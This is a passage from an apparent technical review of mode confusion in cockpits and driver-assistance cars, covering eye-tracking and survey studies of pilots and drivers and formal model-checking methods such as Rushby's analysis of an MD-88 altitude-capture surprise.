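To respond correctly to a mode change, a pilot has to see the label, take it in, understand what the mode does, work out what will happen next, and act. Eye tracking measures only where the pilot is looking. Mumaw and Billman give several reasons why a pilot who looks at the label may not complete the other steps. The pilot may be thinking about a holiday or working out a complicated radio instruction. People also miss things they do not expect. In an experiment by Simons and Chabris, almost half of the viewers who were following one part of the action in a video failed to notice something odd in the same place, such as a person in a gorilla suit walking through.

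A pilot can read the label HOLD correctly without knowing it means that the autothrottle has stopped controlling airspeed. In the Asiana crash, a recording of the pilot's eyes could have shown investigators whether he looked at the label, but not what he thought it meant.

Pilots who don't look directly at a mode display may still notice a change, because people can pick up some changes from the corner of the eye. This matters when interpreting a 2006 study by Björklund and colleagues, which Sarter's 2024 report summarises. They tracked the eyes of 12 professional pilots on simulated flights from Amsterdam to London, on a newer version of the 737 than the one Sarter and Woods had used. The pilots never looked to check the new mode after about 40% of the 418 mode changes. They looked within 10 seconds after 47% of the changes, and between 10 and 20 seconds after the remaining 13%. It made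 no significant difference whether the pilot or the automation had caused the change.

Crews seem to keep track of the automation mostly by watching what the aircraft does. In the 2007 study, pilots spent 2.5% of the time looking at the mode display. Their glances at it lasted 0.4 seconds on average, compared with 0.6 seconds for other parts of the same screen. Huettig and colleagues found a similar share, 4.7%, in an Airbus A340 simulator in 1999. In Dill and Young's 2015 study for NASA, at least one of the two pilots was looking at the mode display for about 12% of the flight. This higher figure is not directly comparable, because it combines two pilots and the flights were difficult approaches, some with equipment failures and bad data.

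Watching the aircraft works well when a wrong mode quickly produces a wrong altitude, speed or heading, but not when two modes make the aircraft fly the same way for a while. An aircraft in VNAV ALT cruises normally until it fails to descend on schedule, so until then the mode display is the pilots' main clue. On the Asiana approach, the mode label also changed before the flight did, but the falling airspeed then gave the crew a second warning while they could still have abandoned the landing.

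Researchers can also measure what a pilot has taken in by interrupting the flight and asking. Diez and colleagues did this with five Boeing 777 pilots in 2001, stopping them six times on each flight. The pilots remembered altitude, speed and position well. They knew that some mode was engaged but often could not say which, particularly for vertical navigation. However, pilots who expect such questions may watch the display more closely than they otherwise would.

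Mumaw and Billman think the pilot's actions may be the best single measure, because a pilot who takes the right action at the right moment has probably completed every step before it. The 737 pilot who would have disconnected the autothrottle out of habit is an exception, so they also recommend asking pilots to explain their actions and testing their knowledge of the modes.

Most of this evidence is old. Sarter's 2024 report reviews 20 eye-tracking studies. Only five examined how pilots monitor automation, and the most recent of those is Dill and Young's. Pilots of both Boeing and Airbus types have shown the preference for watching the aircraft's behaviour, and airliners still display their modes as short text labels, so the preference probably persists. The exact percentages may not apply to newer cockpits or to pilots with different training.

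### Surprises in everyday flying

Simulator studies pack several rare events into an hour, so they cannot show how often such events cause trouble in service. A survey of 200 airline pilots in *Models of Automation Surprise*, by de Boer and Dekker, gives a rough estimate of three surprises a year per pilot. The pilots flew a median of 28 flights a month, so that is about one surprise for every hundred flights. The researchers asked them to describe the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?"

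In about 90% of these cases, the surprise did not put the aircraft into an undesired state, and only one case led to damage. *Automation surprise* (de Boer and Hurts, 2017), an earlier analysis of the same survey, estimated that each pilot has a surprise serious enough to report once every one to three years. Surprises were more common among pilots with less flying experience, in more complex modes, and during duty periods longer than eight hours.

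De Boer and Dekker used the survey to compare two explanations for automation surprises. One is that pilots become complacent, trusting the automation too much and no longer checking it. De Boer and Dekker reasoned that complacent pilots would usually need an alarm or a colleague to point out the problem, and would trust the system much less afterwards. The other explanation is that pilots interpret what they see based on what they already believe, until the mismatch becomes too large to ignore. They would then notice the problem themselves and would not necessarily lose trust in the system.

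The answers fitted the second explanation better. Of the pilots who said how they discovered the surprise, 89% noticed it themselves, while an alerting system warned 7% and a colleague warned 5%. Of the pilots who described a surprise, 59% said their trust in the system had not changed.

This evidence against complacency is weaker than it looks. The survey could not count problems that complacent pilots never noticed. The paper also understates how often pilots blamed too much trust. They named it in 38 of the 180 surprises (21%), but the paper reports 12%, which is the share of all 315 causes that pilots listed. That 12% can't be compared directly with the paper's 63% for system malfunctions, which is a share of the surprises.

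Pilots can also notice a surprise without understanding it. Many of the 747-400 pilots whose aircraft failed to descend could see that something was wrong but did not know why. Pilots in that position may well keep the false belief that led to the surprise.

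## Testing what drivers believe about their cars

Unlike airline pilots, drivers usually have no training on the model they drive and no colleague to notice their mistakes. *Do I have it?* (Mohammad, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that dealers tend to explain a car's automation briefly, if at all, and that many drivers therefore learn by trial and error. People who rent a car or buy one second-hand often get no explanation.

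Drivers also have more modes to confuse than they did when cruise control was the only automation. Many Level 2 systems require the driver to hold the steering wheel, but some newer ones allow hands-free driving as long as the driver watches the road. Level 3 lets the driver stop watching and do something else until the car issues a take-over request. Buyers can now get all of these in a single car, as Plum and Shi (2025) point out in *Raising Awareness for Confusion*.

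What a driver learns in one car may be wrong in the next. In *Who is performing the driving tasks after interventions?*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2024) compared the owner's manuals of cars from nine brands. Pressing the brake turned off speed control in all nine, but turned off steering assistance in only some.

### Whether the car has the function

The most basic false belief is about which functions the car has. Mohammad and colleagues surveyed 1,487 US owners online in the summer of 2025. Their cars were all from model year 2021 or later and, according to a Consumer Reports catalogue, came standard with both parts of a Level 2 system: adaptive cruise control for speed and lane keeping assistance for steering. Yet 17.1% of the owners said their car had no adaptive cruise control, and 29.4% said it had no lane keeping.

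About 73% of the owners said they were very or fully confident in their answer about adaptive cruise control, and about 78% said the same about lane keeping. They were slightly more confident about the function they more often got wrong. Owners of newer cars did better. The share who were right about lane keeping rose from about 61% for 2021 models to over 90% for 2025 models.

When drivers were both confident and right about a function, the reason they gave most often was that they had used it. This doesn't prove that trying a function teaches drivers that their car has it, since drivers who already know about it are more likely to try it.

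These figures have two weaknesses. The researchers checked answers against a catalogue rather than against each car, so some owners who disagreed with it may have been right. Also, because every car in the sample should have had both functions, anyone who answered "yes" counted as correct, including people who were guessing. The survey therefore could not detect the opposite mistake, where a driver relies on a function that the car lacks. That mistake is probably more dangerous, because a driver who wrongly expects the car to brake for traffic may not brake in time, while one who doesn't know about lane keeping may be startled when the wheel moves.

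### Which mode is active

Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025), in *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, tested whether drivers on a real road know which mode is active. Sixteen people drove a modified Volvo on a city highway in Gothenburg. The car offered manual driving, Level 2 and what seemed to be Level 3, but a second driver hidden in the back seat took over whenever the participant switched Level 3 on. All the participants regularly drove cars with adaptive cruise control, and the researchers explained Level 2 and Level 3 to them beforehand.

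Each participant drove for about 45 minutes and thought aloud while cameras recorded their hands and the dashboard. Afterwards, the researchers interviewed them. They counted these errors:

| What the driver did | Times | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Turned off Level 2 by accident | 6 | 3 |
| Tried to start Level 3 where it was not available | 19 | 4 or 15 |
| Took both hands off the wheel in Level 2 | 11 | 5 |
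| Kept their hands on the wheel in Level 3 | 12 | 3 |
| Was unsure of the mode after Level 3 ended | 3 | 3 |

According to the paper's text, four drivers tried to start Level 3 where it was not available, but its table gives the number as 15. Four is more likely to be correct, because a later analysis of the same drives attributed errors of this kind to only five drivers.

The three drivers who turned off Level 2 by accident had pressed the brake or held down the accelerator. They eventually noticed from the dashboard that it was off but did not know why, and some accidentally turned it off again.

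After Level 3 ended, the car always returned to manual driving. Three drivers were then unsure of the mode, and two of them had been using Level 2 earlier and expected it to come back. A driver with that expectation will think the car is still helping to steer when it isn't. All three cases happened at the driver's first take-over request, so people may quickly learn that the car returns to manual.

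The cameras recorded what drivers did with their hands, so the researchers had to infer what the drivers believed. In two of the 11 hands-off cases, the driver held their hands close to the wheel, apparently to test the system. Kim and colleagues suggest that in the other nine, the drivers may have mistaken Level 2 for Level 3, misunderstood the instructions, or got used to letting go in Level 3 and kept doing it in Level 2 even though they knew the mode had changed.

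Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson (2025), in *Mind Over Matter*, reanalysed the same drives, matching each error on the video with what the driver said at the time and in the interview. They left out anything a driver described as a deliberate test. They found 25 cases of mode confusion in eight drivers, close to the total of 26 in the last three rows of the table.

The drivers' comments were more useful for explaining the errors than for revising the count. Novakazi and colleagues attributed 24 of the 25 cases to a misunderstanding of what the two systems were for. One driver said of Level 3, "I'm not sure if you're supposed to not hold the steering wheel." Two others responded to a take-over request by adjusting their hands on the wheel, because they thought they had been holding it wrongly, and did not press the buttons that would have given them control.

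Some drivers also said the law made them responsible for everything the car did. A driver who holds the wheel in Level 3 for that reason may know which mode is active, so some of the 25 cases may not be mode confusion. The drivers were new to the car and had researchers sitting with them. The study shows that people can make these mistakes within minutes of an explanation, but 16 drivers are too few to estimate how often owners make them.

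### What the car does when the driver steers

Drivers passing a truck often move to one side of their lane to give it more room. In *Design intent gets lost in translation*, Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) asked owners of cars with lane centring, which keeps the car in the middle of the lane, what the system would do if they steered this way. They worked with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research body.

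The correct answer depended on the car. At the time, the Ford and Nissan systems stayed on when the driver steered and let the driver choose a position within the lane. Tesla's Autopilot turned off its lane centring, and the driver had to switch it back on. GM's Super Cruise also stopped, but it could resume by itself after the driver returned to the centre of the lane and stopped steering. Even then, the restart could be delayed, according to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024).

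The researchers surveyed 1,260 owners online, about 315 for each of the four makers, between August 2023 and March 2024. All of them used their system at least sometimes. To take part, they also had to find three pieces of information on a picture of a dashboard from their make of car, which 1,491 other people failed to do. The owners then watched a video of a driver moving gently from one side of the lane to the other and said how they thought their own system would respond.

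Most owners in each of the four groups thought their system would stay on, which was true of the Ford and Nissan systems but not the Tesla and GM ones. Only a small minority in each group thought the system would switch off completely, as Tesla's does. The Tesla owners had had their cars for 21 months on average, so long ownership does not reliably correct the false belief.

The Ford and Nissan owners' correct answers are weak evidence that they knew how their cars worked, because Tesla and GM owners gave much the same answers about systems that behaved differently. Most people may assume that lane centring stays on, and some happen to own a car in which it does.

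A Tesla driver with this false belief could steer away from a truck, relax their grip and expect the car to return to the centre of the lane. The car would still control its speed, but nobody would be steering.

Owners were also unsure when they could let go of the wheel. The Tesla and Nissan systems in the survey required hands on the wheel, but 45% of Tesla owners and 38% of Nissan owners thought they could let go for 30 seconds or longer. The GM and Ford systems allowed hands-free driving on certain roads, but 59% of GM owners and 46% of Ford owners thought their systems were not designed for long periods of hands-free driving.

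The four groups had similar beliefs about steering but differed in what they said they would do. The researchers showed them videos of a car overtaking a pickup with a trailer. When the pickup had been weaving, Ford and Nissan owners were 48% less likely than Tesla and GM owners to say they would keep both hands off the wheel. The absolute difference was small, at about 5% compared with 10%.

Drivers may have learned from daily use to act in a way that suits their system, even though they can't describe how it works. This would be the reverse of what Sarter and Woods called inert knowledge, which they found in pilots who could explain a mode but did not use what they knew. The explanation may instead be that more cautious people prefer certain makes. The researchers accounted for how often owners normally drove hands-free, but they could not rule this out. They also recorded only what people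 said they would do, not how they drove.

### Who is driving after an intervention

Steering is only one way to intervene. In their 2024 survey, Kim and colleagues asked 838 licensed drivers, mostly in the US and the UK, to imagine pressing the brake, turning the wheel or pressing the accelerator while the automation was on. The respondents then said who would mainly control the speed, the distance to the vehicle ahead and the steering. These are the shares who said the driver would, for a Level 2 system:

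| What the driver does | Speed | Distance | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presses the brake | 87% | 85% | 77% |
| Turns the steering wheel | 46% | 47% | 94% |
| Presses the accelerator | 86% | 73% | 44% |

People mostly agreed that acting on the steering or the speed would give them control of it, but they disagreed about whether the car would keep controlling the other. Nearly half thought that turning the wheel would also give them control of the speed, but automatic speed control stayed on in all nine production cars the researchers compared. A driver who steers onto an exit ramp with that belief could be surprised in the same way as Degani, whose cruise control was still engaged when he lifted his foot.

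Respondents also expected cars to handle steering more uniformly than they do. Almost all thought that turning the wheel would give the driver control of steering, but only five of the nine cars turned off their steering assistance when the driver did this. 56% expected the car to keep steering after the driver pressed the accelerator, a belief that investigators of the Katy crash would need to consider.

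These answers don't show how many people are wrong about their own cars. The questions weren't about a particular model, and only 435 of the respondents had ever used adaptive cruise control. The word "mainly" also complicates the comparison, because many lane keeping systems only help with the steering, so a driver who says they do most of it may be right even when the system is on. Fewer than 3% of answers were "I don't know". The paper presents this as a sign of confidence, but people often guess in surveys.

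With Level 3, more people expected the car to keep driving. If the driver pressed the brake, 48% thought the car would still steer, compared with 23% for Level 2. A take-over request was much clearer, and fewer than 10% thought the car would control anything afterwards. Two of the Gothenburg drivers had expected the car to return to Level 2 at that point. The survey did not mention an earlier mode, so respondents may not have considered that possibility.

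More than 99% of respondents said they would keep their hands on the wheel after intervening in Level 2. In Gothenburg, five of 16 drivers took their hands off the wheel in Level 2, and 81% of the Tesla owners in the IIHS survey said they drove hands-free at least sometimes. The situations differ, since the first group was imagining the moment just after intervening. Still, the gap is a reason not to treat answers about an imagined drive as a measure of behavior.

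### How a behavioural test misclassifies drivers

Drivers' behaviour can also be a misleading guide to what they believe. Plum and Shi, at Germany's Federal Highway and Transport Research Institute, argue that researchers too readily take suitable behaviour as proof of mode awareness and unsuitable behaviour as proof of mode confusion. In their example, a driver who answers a text message while using a Level 2 system may think the car is in Level 3, or may know it is in Level 2 and decide that the message is worth the risk. Boos, Feldhütter and colleagues (2020), in *Mode Errors and Intentional Violations in Visual Monitoring*, had already drawn this distinction for drivers who stop watching the road.

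The mistake can also go the other way. A driver who wrongly thinks the car is in Level 3 may still hold the wheel out of habit, or because the dashboard displays a reminder. Suppose that 100 drivers are using a Level 2 system, that 20 of them think it is Level 3, and that a researcher counts everyone who lets go of the wheel as confused. With these invented numbers, the results might be:

| | Hands off: counted as confused | Hands on: counted as aware | Total |
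|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks Level 3 is active | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Knows Level 2 is active | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| Total | 28 | 72 | 100 |

The researcher would report 28 confused drivers, but only 12 of them would be confused, and the test would miss eight other confused drivers. It would put 24 of the 100 drivers in the wrong group. The total can be correct even when the test misclassifies individual drivers. If only eight of the drivers who knew the mode had let go, the researcher would have reported the correct total of 20 confused drivers, but 16 people would still have been in the wrong group.

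The same reasoning shows what a researcher would need to know to correct the count. Let *p* be the share of drivers who are confused, *a* the share of confused drivers who let go, and *b* the share of aware drivers who let go. The share *r* that the researcher sees letting go is then:

*r* = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*, which gives *p* = (*r* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*)

In Gothenburg, *r* was 5/16, or about 31%. If 60% of confused drivers (*a*) and 20% of aware drivers (*b*) let go, about 28% of drivers were confused. If *b* is 30% instead, the estimate drops to about 4%. The study could not measure *a* or *b*, so the hands-off count is consistent with either estimate.

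This also affects comparisons between dashboards. The drivers in Gothenburg let go of the wheel in Level 2 four times with a display that showed a large picture of a hand on the wheel, and seven times with one that used a small icon. The picture may have helped them understand the mode, or they may have followed it as an instruction without knowing which mode was active. In the table above, following the instruction would move a driver from the left column to the right without changing the row.

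Researchers have no standard test of drivers' mode awareness, and Plum and Shi found that they don't define it the same way either. Some include knowing which modes the car has, while others mean only knowing which mode is active. By the first definition, an owner who doesn't know the car has lane keeping lacks mode awareness even before driving. Rates from studies that use different definitions therefore can't be compared.

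Plum and Shi recommend combining several measures, as Novakazi and colleagues did. Of the 28 drivers who let go of the wheel, 12 were confused and 16 weren't, and asking them which mode was active could separate the two groups. But the question can prompt drivers to check the dashboard, and those who knowingly broke the rules have a reason to say they were confused.

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) used a similar combination to study drivers' sense of control and responsibility. In a simulator, 24 drivers overtook other vehicles with automation that sometimes failed without warning. The researchers compared the driving data with the drivers' ratings and comments. The comments helped explain the ratings by showing that drivers felt less in control when the automation resisted their steering.

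A test modelled on the pilots' aborted takeoff could show more clearly what drivers believe about lane centring. On a closed track, a researcher could ask Tesla owners to move to one side of the lane and then drive on as they normally would. Before anything else happened, the researcher would ask what they expected the car to do next. Owners who relaxed their grip and said the car would return to the centre would have shown the same false belief in two independent ways. The number who gave that answer but kept steering would show how often a test of behaviour alone misses the belief.

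## Checking a design for mode confusion before it is used

Tests on pilots and drivers need a working machine or simulator, and by then changing the design is expensive. Designers can look for problems earlier by writing down both the machine and the operator's mental model as sets of rules and having a computer compare them. The technique is called model checking, and engineers also use it to find faults in computer hardware and communication protocols. It has four steps:

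1. Write the machine as a set of states, with rules for how each event moves it from one state to another. An event can be something the operator does, such as pressing a button, or something that happens anyway, such as reaching an altitude.
2. Write the operator's mental model in the same way. It usually has fewer states, because people leave out details they don't think they need.
3. Choose what the two must agree on, such as whether the aircraft will level off.
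4. Run both on the same events, in every possible order, until they disagree or no combination of states is left to try.

If they disagree, the program prints the sequence of events that led to the disagreement. The designer can then change the machine, its displays or the training.

*Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) compares model checking with testing a design with test pilots. A test pilot behaves more like an airline pilot than any set of rules does, but can fly only a small fraction of the possible scenarios. The Airbus A320's certification tests, for example, did not reveal that crews would confuse its two descent modes.

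### The climb that didn't stop

Rushby's example comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. One crew abandoned an approach, levelled off at 2,100 feet, and was then cleared to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain set 5,000 feet on the control panel. This armed altitude capture, the function that makes the autopilot level off at that altitude. He also selected a climb of about 2,000 feet per minute.

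At 4,000 feet, the captain switched to a mode that holds a chosen airspeed during the climb. Three seconds later, the aircraft was close enough to 5,000 feet for the autopilot to start levelling off, and the autopilot changed to a mode labelled ALT CAP. A tenth of a second after that, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute. The aircraft climbed straight through 5,000 feet. "Oops, it didn't arm," he said, and pressed the altitude hold button. The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

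Altitude capture had in fact armed. But the autopilot disarms it on entering ALT CAP, because ALT CAP takes over levelling off. When the captain turned the wheel, the autopilot switched from ALT CAP to vertical-speed mode, and nothing remained to stop the climb. Half a second earlier, the same turn would only have changed the rate of climb to 5,000 feet. The only sign of danger on the mode display was that "ALT" no longer appeared as armed, and nobody could have read that in a tenth of a second.

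To find this problem by computer, Rushby wrote rules for the autopilot and for a belief that a pilot might plausibly hold, which is that capture stays armed until the aircraft reaches the chosen altitude or the pilot disarms it:

| Event | Autopilot | Pilot's mental model |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot presses the capture button | Capture switches between armed and disarmed | The same |
| Pilot selects vertical speed, airspeed or altitude hold | The mode changes, and capture stays as it was | The same |
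| Aircraft gets near the chosen altitude | If capture is armed, the mode changes to ALT CAP and capture disarms | Nothing changes |
| Aircraft reaches the chosen altitude | If the mode is ALT CAP or capture is armed, the mode changes to altitude hold and capture disarms | If capture is armed, the aircraft levels off and capture disarms |

The mental model leaves out ALT CAP, which is not in itself a mistake, since a pilot could fly safely without knowing how the autopilot levels off. Rushby therefore required only that the pilot think capture is on exactly when the autopilot is set to level off, either because capture is armed or because the mode is ALT CAP.

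A program called Murφ (pronounced "Murphy") found a violation in 0.24 seconds:

| Event | Mode | Capture armed? | Set to level off? | Pilot thinks so? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No | No |
| Pilot presses the capture button | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft gets near the altitude | ALT CAP | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | **No** | **Yes** |

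Nancy Leveson and Everett Palmer had already analysed the same case by hand and proposed fixing it by keeping capture armed until the autopilot is holding the altitude. Turning the wheel during ALT CAP would then change the rate of climb without cancelling the capture.

Rushby made this change and ran the search again. The original mismatch was gone, but a new one appeared. If the pilot selected altitude hold partway up, the repaired autopilot disarmed capture, and the pilot would still think it was armed. Leveson and Palmer had not reported this problem, although they had warned that their repair might conflict with other goals. Rushby changed the rules so that altitude hold suspended capture instead of disarming it.

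The next search showed that pressing the capture button during ALT CAP would disarm capture but leave the aircraft levelling off. He made the autopilot ignore the button in that mode. Murφ then searched all seven states the combined system could reach and found no mismatch.

That last repair works only if the pilot realises when the autopilot has ignored a press. Rushby's rules include this generous assumption, since they leave the pilot's belief unchanged after such a press. A pilot who thought the press had cancelled the capture would be surprised when the aircraft levelled off.

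Rushby wrote these rules to explain the method and did not know how closely they matched the real autopilot. He also knew which problem he was looking for, so finding it doesn't show that the method can predict surprises nobody has seen. The altitude hold problem is better evidence that it can, because two experts had examined that design by hand and had not reported the problem.

Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot, who sometimes misremembers whether capture is armed. This produced many mismatches. He then added a light that was on whenever capture was armed and assumed that the pilot checked it before every action. The pilot's belief was then correct after every action. But real pilots often don't look at the mode display, even after the mode has changed.

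### A definition based on refinement

Engineers normally check a machine against a written specification. In *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions*, Bredereke and Lankenau (2004) use the operator's mental model as the specification instead. By their definition, mode confusion occurs when the machine, as the operator perceives it, fails to meet that specification in a way that affects safety.

They express this in a mathematical language for describing processes. A trace is a sequence of events that a process can go through. A failure is a pair (*s*, *X*), where *s* is a trace and *X* is a set of events that the process may refuse to carry out after it. Let *S* be the machine's behaviour as the operator senses it and *M* the behaviour that the mental model allows, both reduced to what matters for safety. *S* refines *M* if:

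traces(*S*) ⊆ traces(*M*) and failures(*S*) ⊆ failures(*M*)

There is mode confusion if the machine can do something the operator has ruled out, or can fail to do something the operator is counting on. The MD-88 captain, for example, was counting on the aircraft to level off.

These conditions apply to everything the machine might do later, so mode confusion can exist before anything looks wrong. Bredereke and Lankenau give a small example in which the machine and the mental model diverge at the second input but produce the same outputs until the fourth. Degani's mode confusion was similarly hidden during the ten miles he drove with his cruise control overridden.

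The definition also allows for an operator who is unsure. Someone who dials a number doesn't know whether the line will be busy, so they expect either a ringing tone or a busy tone. They would be surprised only if their own phone started ringing. Most other researchers who use such tools require the machine and the mental model to match exactly, which Bredereke and Lankenau consider stricter than necessary.

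Under this definition, however, an operator who had no idea what the machine would do could never be confused, because they would have no expectations to contradict. *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems* (Moses and Shamo, 2013) proposes a test that this operator would fail. It requires an operator's knowledge to be sound, meaning true, and adequate, meaning that the operator can always tell when the system is doing something it shouldn't.

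Bredereke and Lankenau trace mode confusion to four causes. Operators may have learned something false about the machine, or they may leave out something important when they simplify what they know. They may also miss an event, or lose track of the mode despite having seen every event. The remedy depends on the cause: better manuals help with false knowledge, for example, and a signal for every choice the machine makes by itself helps with missed events.

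They applied their approach to a wheelchair that steers around obstacles automatically. The user does not command the switch to obstacle avoidance and may not notice it, so they would probably keep the joystick where it was. The chair would then head in the wrong direction after passing the obstacle. To prevent this, the software interprets the joystick relative to the chair's heading when the manoeuvre began, which brings the chair back to its original course. This fits what the user expects, but it means the same joystick position can steer the chair differently during a manoeuvre. Their automated check of the obstacle avoidance found several mode confusion problems, which they resolved.

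### Looking for risky features

Designers can also search for trouble without writing down a mental model. Leveson's group identified six features of a design that tend to cause mode confusion, which Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues, in *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, list and apply:

| Feature | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous interface | An input or display means different things in different modes | The A320 window that showed either a rate or an angle of descent |
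| Inconsistent behaviour | Similar situations call for different actions | A pilot must slow an aircraft that is too fast, but the automation speeds up one that is too slow |
| Indirect mode change | The mode changes without a command from the operator | The MD-88 autopilot enters ALT CAP |
| Lack of feedback | The operator can't see the current mode or what will change it | Degani's car did not show that cruise control was engaged |
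| Limits on the operator's authority | The system restricts or ignores a command | Rushby's repaired autopilot ignores the capture button during ALT CAP |
| Unintended side effect | An action does more than the operator meant | Changing the rate of climb cancels altitude capture |

Rodriguez and colleagues tried the list on a partly made-up flight management system, using a pilot's guide for the MD-11 airliner. If the aircraft was going too fast during a descent, the system could stop the descent by itself until the speed dropped. The pilot got a message that the aircraft had exceeded the speed limit, but the mode display did not change. The researchers suggested announcing when the descent stopped and restarted. The mode would still change without a command, but the pilot would be more likely to notice.

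A feature on the list is not necessarily a fault. An autopilot that never changed mode by itself would be much less useful, so pilots and human factors experts still have to decide which cases are dangerous.

Joshi, Miller and Heimdahl (2003), in *Mode Confusion Analysis of a Flight Guidance System Using Formal Methods*, showed how software can help find those cases. They stated a claim that was probably false, such as that nothing could put the system into a certain mode, and had the software find the exceptions. They began with 19 known ways of entering a default mode called ROLL in an example flight guidance system, and the search found two more that people who knew the design well had missed.

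Joshi and colleagues also proved that no two combinations of modes in this system produced the same mode display. Even so, not every change was predictable, because pressing one switch could either turn off the pilot's mode labels or leave them on, depending partly on a setting that appeared only on the copilot's screen. They considered this a minor risk, but the same search could find more serious ones.

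Andre and Degani had used similar reasoning on the cruise control. To predict what a machine will do next, an operator needs an accurate model of it, has to notice the events that change its state, and must know which state it is in now. Andre and Degani required the operator to be able to read the current state from the machine instead of remembering it. They then looked for states that look identical but respond differently to the same action:

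| Actual state at 60 mph | What the controls show | What happens when the driver lifts their foot |
|---|---|---|
| On, no speed set | On | The car keeps slowing down |
| Engaged at 40 mph but overridden | On | The car slows to 40 mph, then holds that speed |

Slowing down to holding 40 mph was also the only change in the system that happened without the driver pressing or switching something. The same check works on simpler devices. Andre and Degani describe a universal remote control that ignores the mute button if the user last selected the video recorder instead of the television. Nothing on the remote shows which device is selected.

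This check assumes an operator who understands the machine perfectly, so the analyst doesn't have to guess at anyone's false beliefs. If even that operator can't predict the result, nobody else can reliably. But the check misses problems that arise because people misunderstand the machine. A cruise control with an "engaged" light would pass, even if drivers misunderstood what the accelerator does. Finding that problem requires a model of what the driver believes.

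### Where the mental model comes from

The main objection to comparing a machine with a mental model is that nobody has verified the mental model. Bredereke and Lankenau concede that it is difficult and expensive to find out what one person believes about a machine. People learn and forget, and they use only the part of their knowledge that seems relevant to the task. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) still describes extracting an accurate mental model as a challenge. With the wrong model, a search could turn up surprises that no pilot would have and miss ones that pilots do have.

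Rushby replies that he is looking for flaws in the design and doesn't need to know what any particular pilot thinks. If a design conflicts with a belief that a sensible pilot might hold, it deserves another look. This is a good reason to examine any mismatch that a search finds. But when a search finds none, the design may still conflict with a belief that the search didn't test.

Designers can base the mental model on what manuals tell operators. Rodriguez and colleagues did this with the MD-11 guide and found that the guide and their system's specification gave different conditions for starting an early descent. They had invented parts of the system, so this isn't evidence about the real MD-11, but in a real project such a difference would be worth fixing whatever pilots believed. Manuals also leave a lot out. Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005) describes research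 that found that the MD-11's training material documented fewer than half of the rules. Pilots have to fill in the rest themselves, and a model based on the manual won't show how they do it.

Designers can use false beliefs that researchers have found in experiments, such as the one Sarter and Woods found about aborted takeoffs. A designer could write it as the rule "the throttles stay where the pilot puts them", and a search would show that the rule fails below 64 knots. A new aircraft has no experienced pilots to test, but designers can borrow beliefs from pilots of an older one. Rushby suggests checking a mental model of the Airbus A320 against the A340 to see what pilots moving between them might get wrong.

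**The simplest adequate model.** Designers can work out the least that operators need to believe about a machine to use it safely, instead of asking what operators do believe. In *Models and Mechanized Methods that Integrate Human Factors into Automation Design*, Crow and Javaux (2000) worked on combining such calculations with human factors research. Wang and Pinto describe a related proposal by Crow and colleagues to start with a model based on questionnaires, then refine and check it until it is the smallest one that is still safe.

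The MD-88 example is small enough to work out by hand. To predict whether the aircraft will level off under Rushby's original rules, a pilot has to distinguish four situations:

- capture is off
- capture is armed
- the mode is ALT CAP and capture is disarmed
- the mode is ALT CAP and the pilot has armed capture again

The captain's supposed mental model had only two states, on and off. Rushby's repaired design needs three, because capture can no longer be disarmed during ALT CAP. If the simplest adequate model of a machine is still too complicated for people to remember, better training is unlikely to solve the problem. In a passage that Bredereke and Lankenau quote, Rushby blames most reported surprises on automation "so poor that no plausible mental model can represent it accurately."

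This approach avoids the objection by identifying what operators need to learn. Only tests on real people can show whether they have learned it. The approach also can't detect inert knowledge, and Rushby acknowledges that his method does not cover difficulty in recalling the right model or too many demands on the operator's attention.

### Recent work and certification

Byrnes and Sturton (2019), in *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, applied similar checks to the specification for a car system that drivers use. They found 23 changes of state for which the specification allowed more than one result, so two cars built from it could behave differently. They also found 52 changes that broke at least one of their rules for keeping the driver informed about the system's state. Some changes may be in both counts.

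Wang and Pinto's survey found few tools that connect a model of the operator to the software that checks it. In their comparison, the studies that modelled operators' beliefs about modes did not handle timing or probability. A search can therefore show that a sequence of events is possible, but not how often it will happen. In the MD-88 simulator, the captain had to turn the wheel after the change to ALT CAP but before the aircraft reached 5,000 feet. Rushby's rules include the order of those events but not how long the captain has to act.

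Other recent work relies more on expert judgement. *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion* (Bishop, Harrington and colleagues, 2023) adapts a hazard analysis method that considers people, software and organisations together. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) recommends that displays show the current mode, what it does, its goals and what will change it. A designer can follow this advice without building a formal model, but may then miss a rare sequence like the one on the MD-88.

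It is unclear whether any manufacturer has used a formal check for mode confusion to get an aircraft or car certified. Regulators do recognise the problem. A 2002 advisory circular on flight guidance systems, quoted by Joshi and colleagues, calls mode confusion "a significant safety concern", and US rules require aircraft to indicate their modes. According to *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (2025), some standards allow, recommend or require mathematical checks of critical systems in general, but what those checks establish can differ from what regulators expect.

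Checking that software meets its specification would not have caught the problem on the MD-88 if the specification required the software to disarm capture in ALT CAP. A regulator who wanted evidence that a design avoids mode confusion would also have to judge whether the operator's mental model used in the check was realistic.

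## Inferring a false belief about the system from the operator's inputs

Designers who search for mode confusion have to consider any belief that a sensible operator might hold. A system in use only has to estimate what one operator believes now, from that operator's inputs. An input that makes little sense in the active mode may come from an unusual goal or from a false belief about the mode, so the system needs a way to weigh the two explanations.

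### Inference that assumes a correct belief

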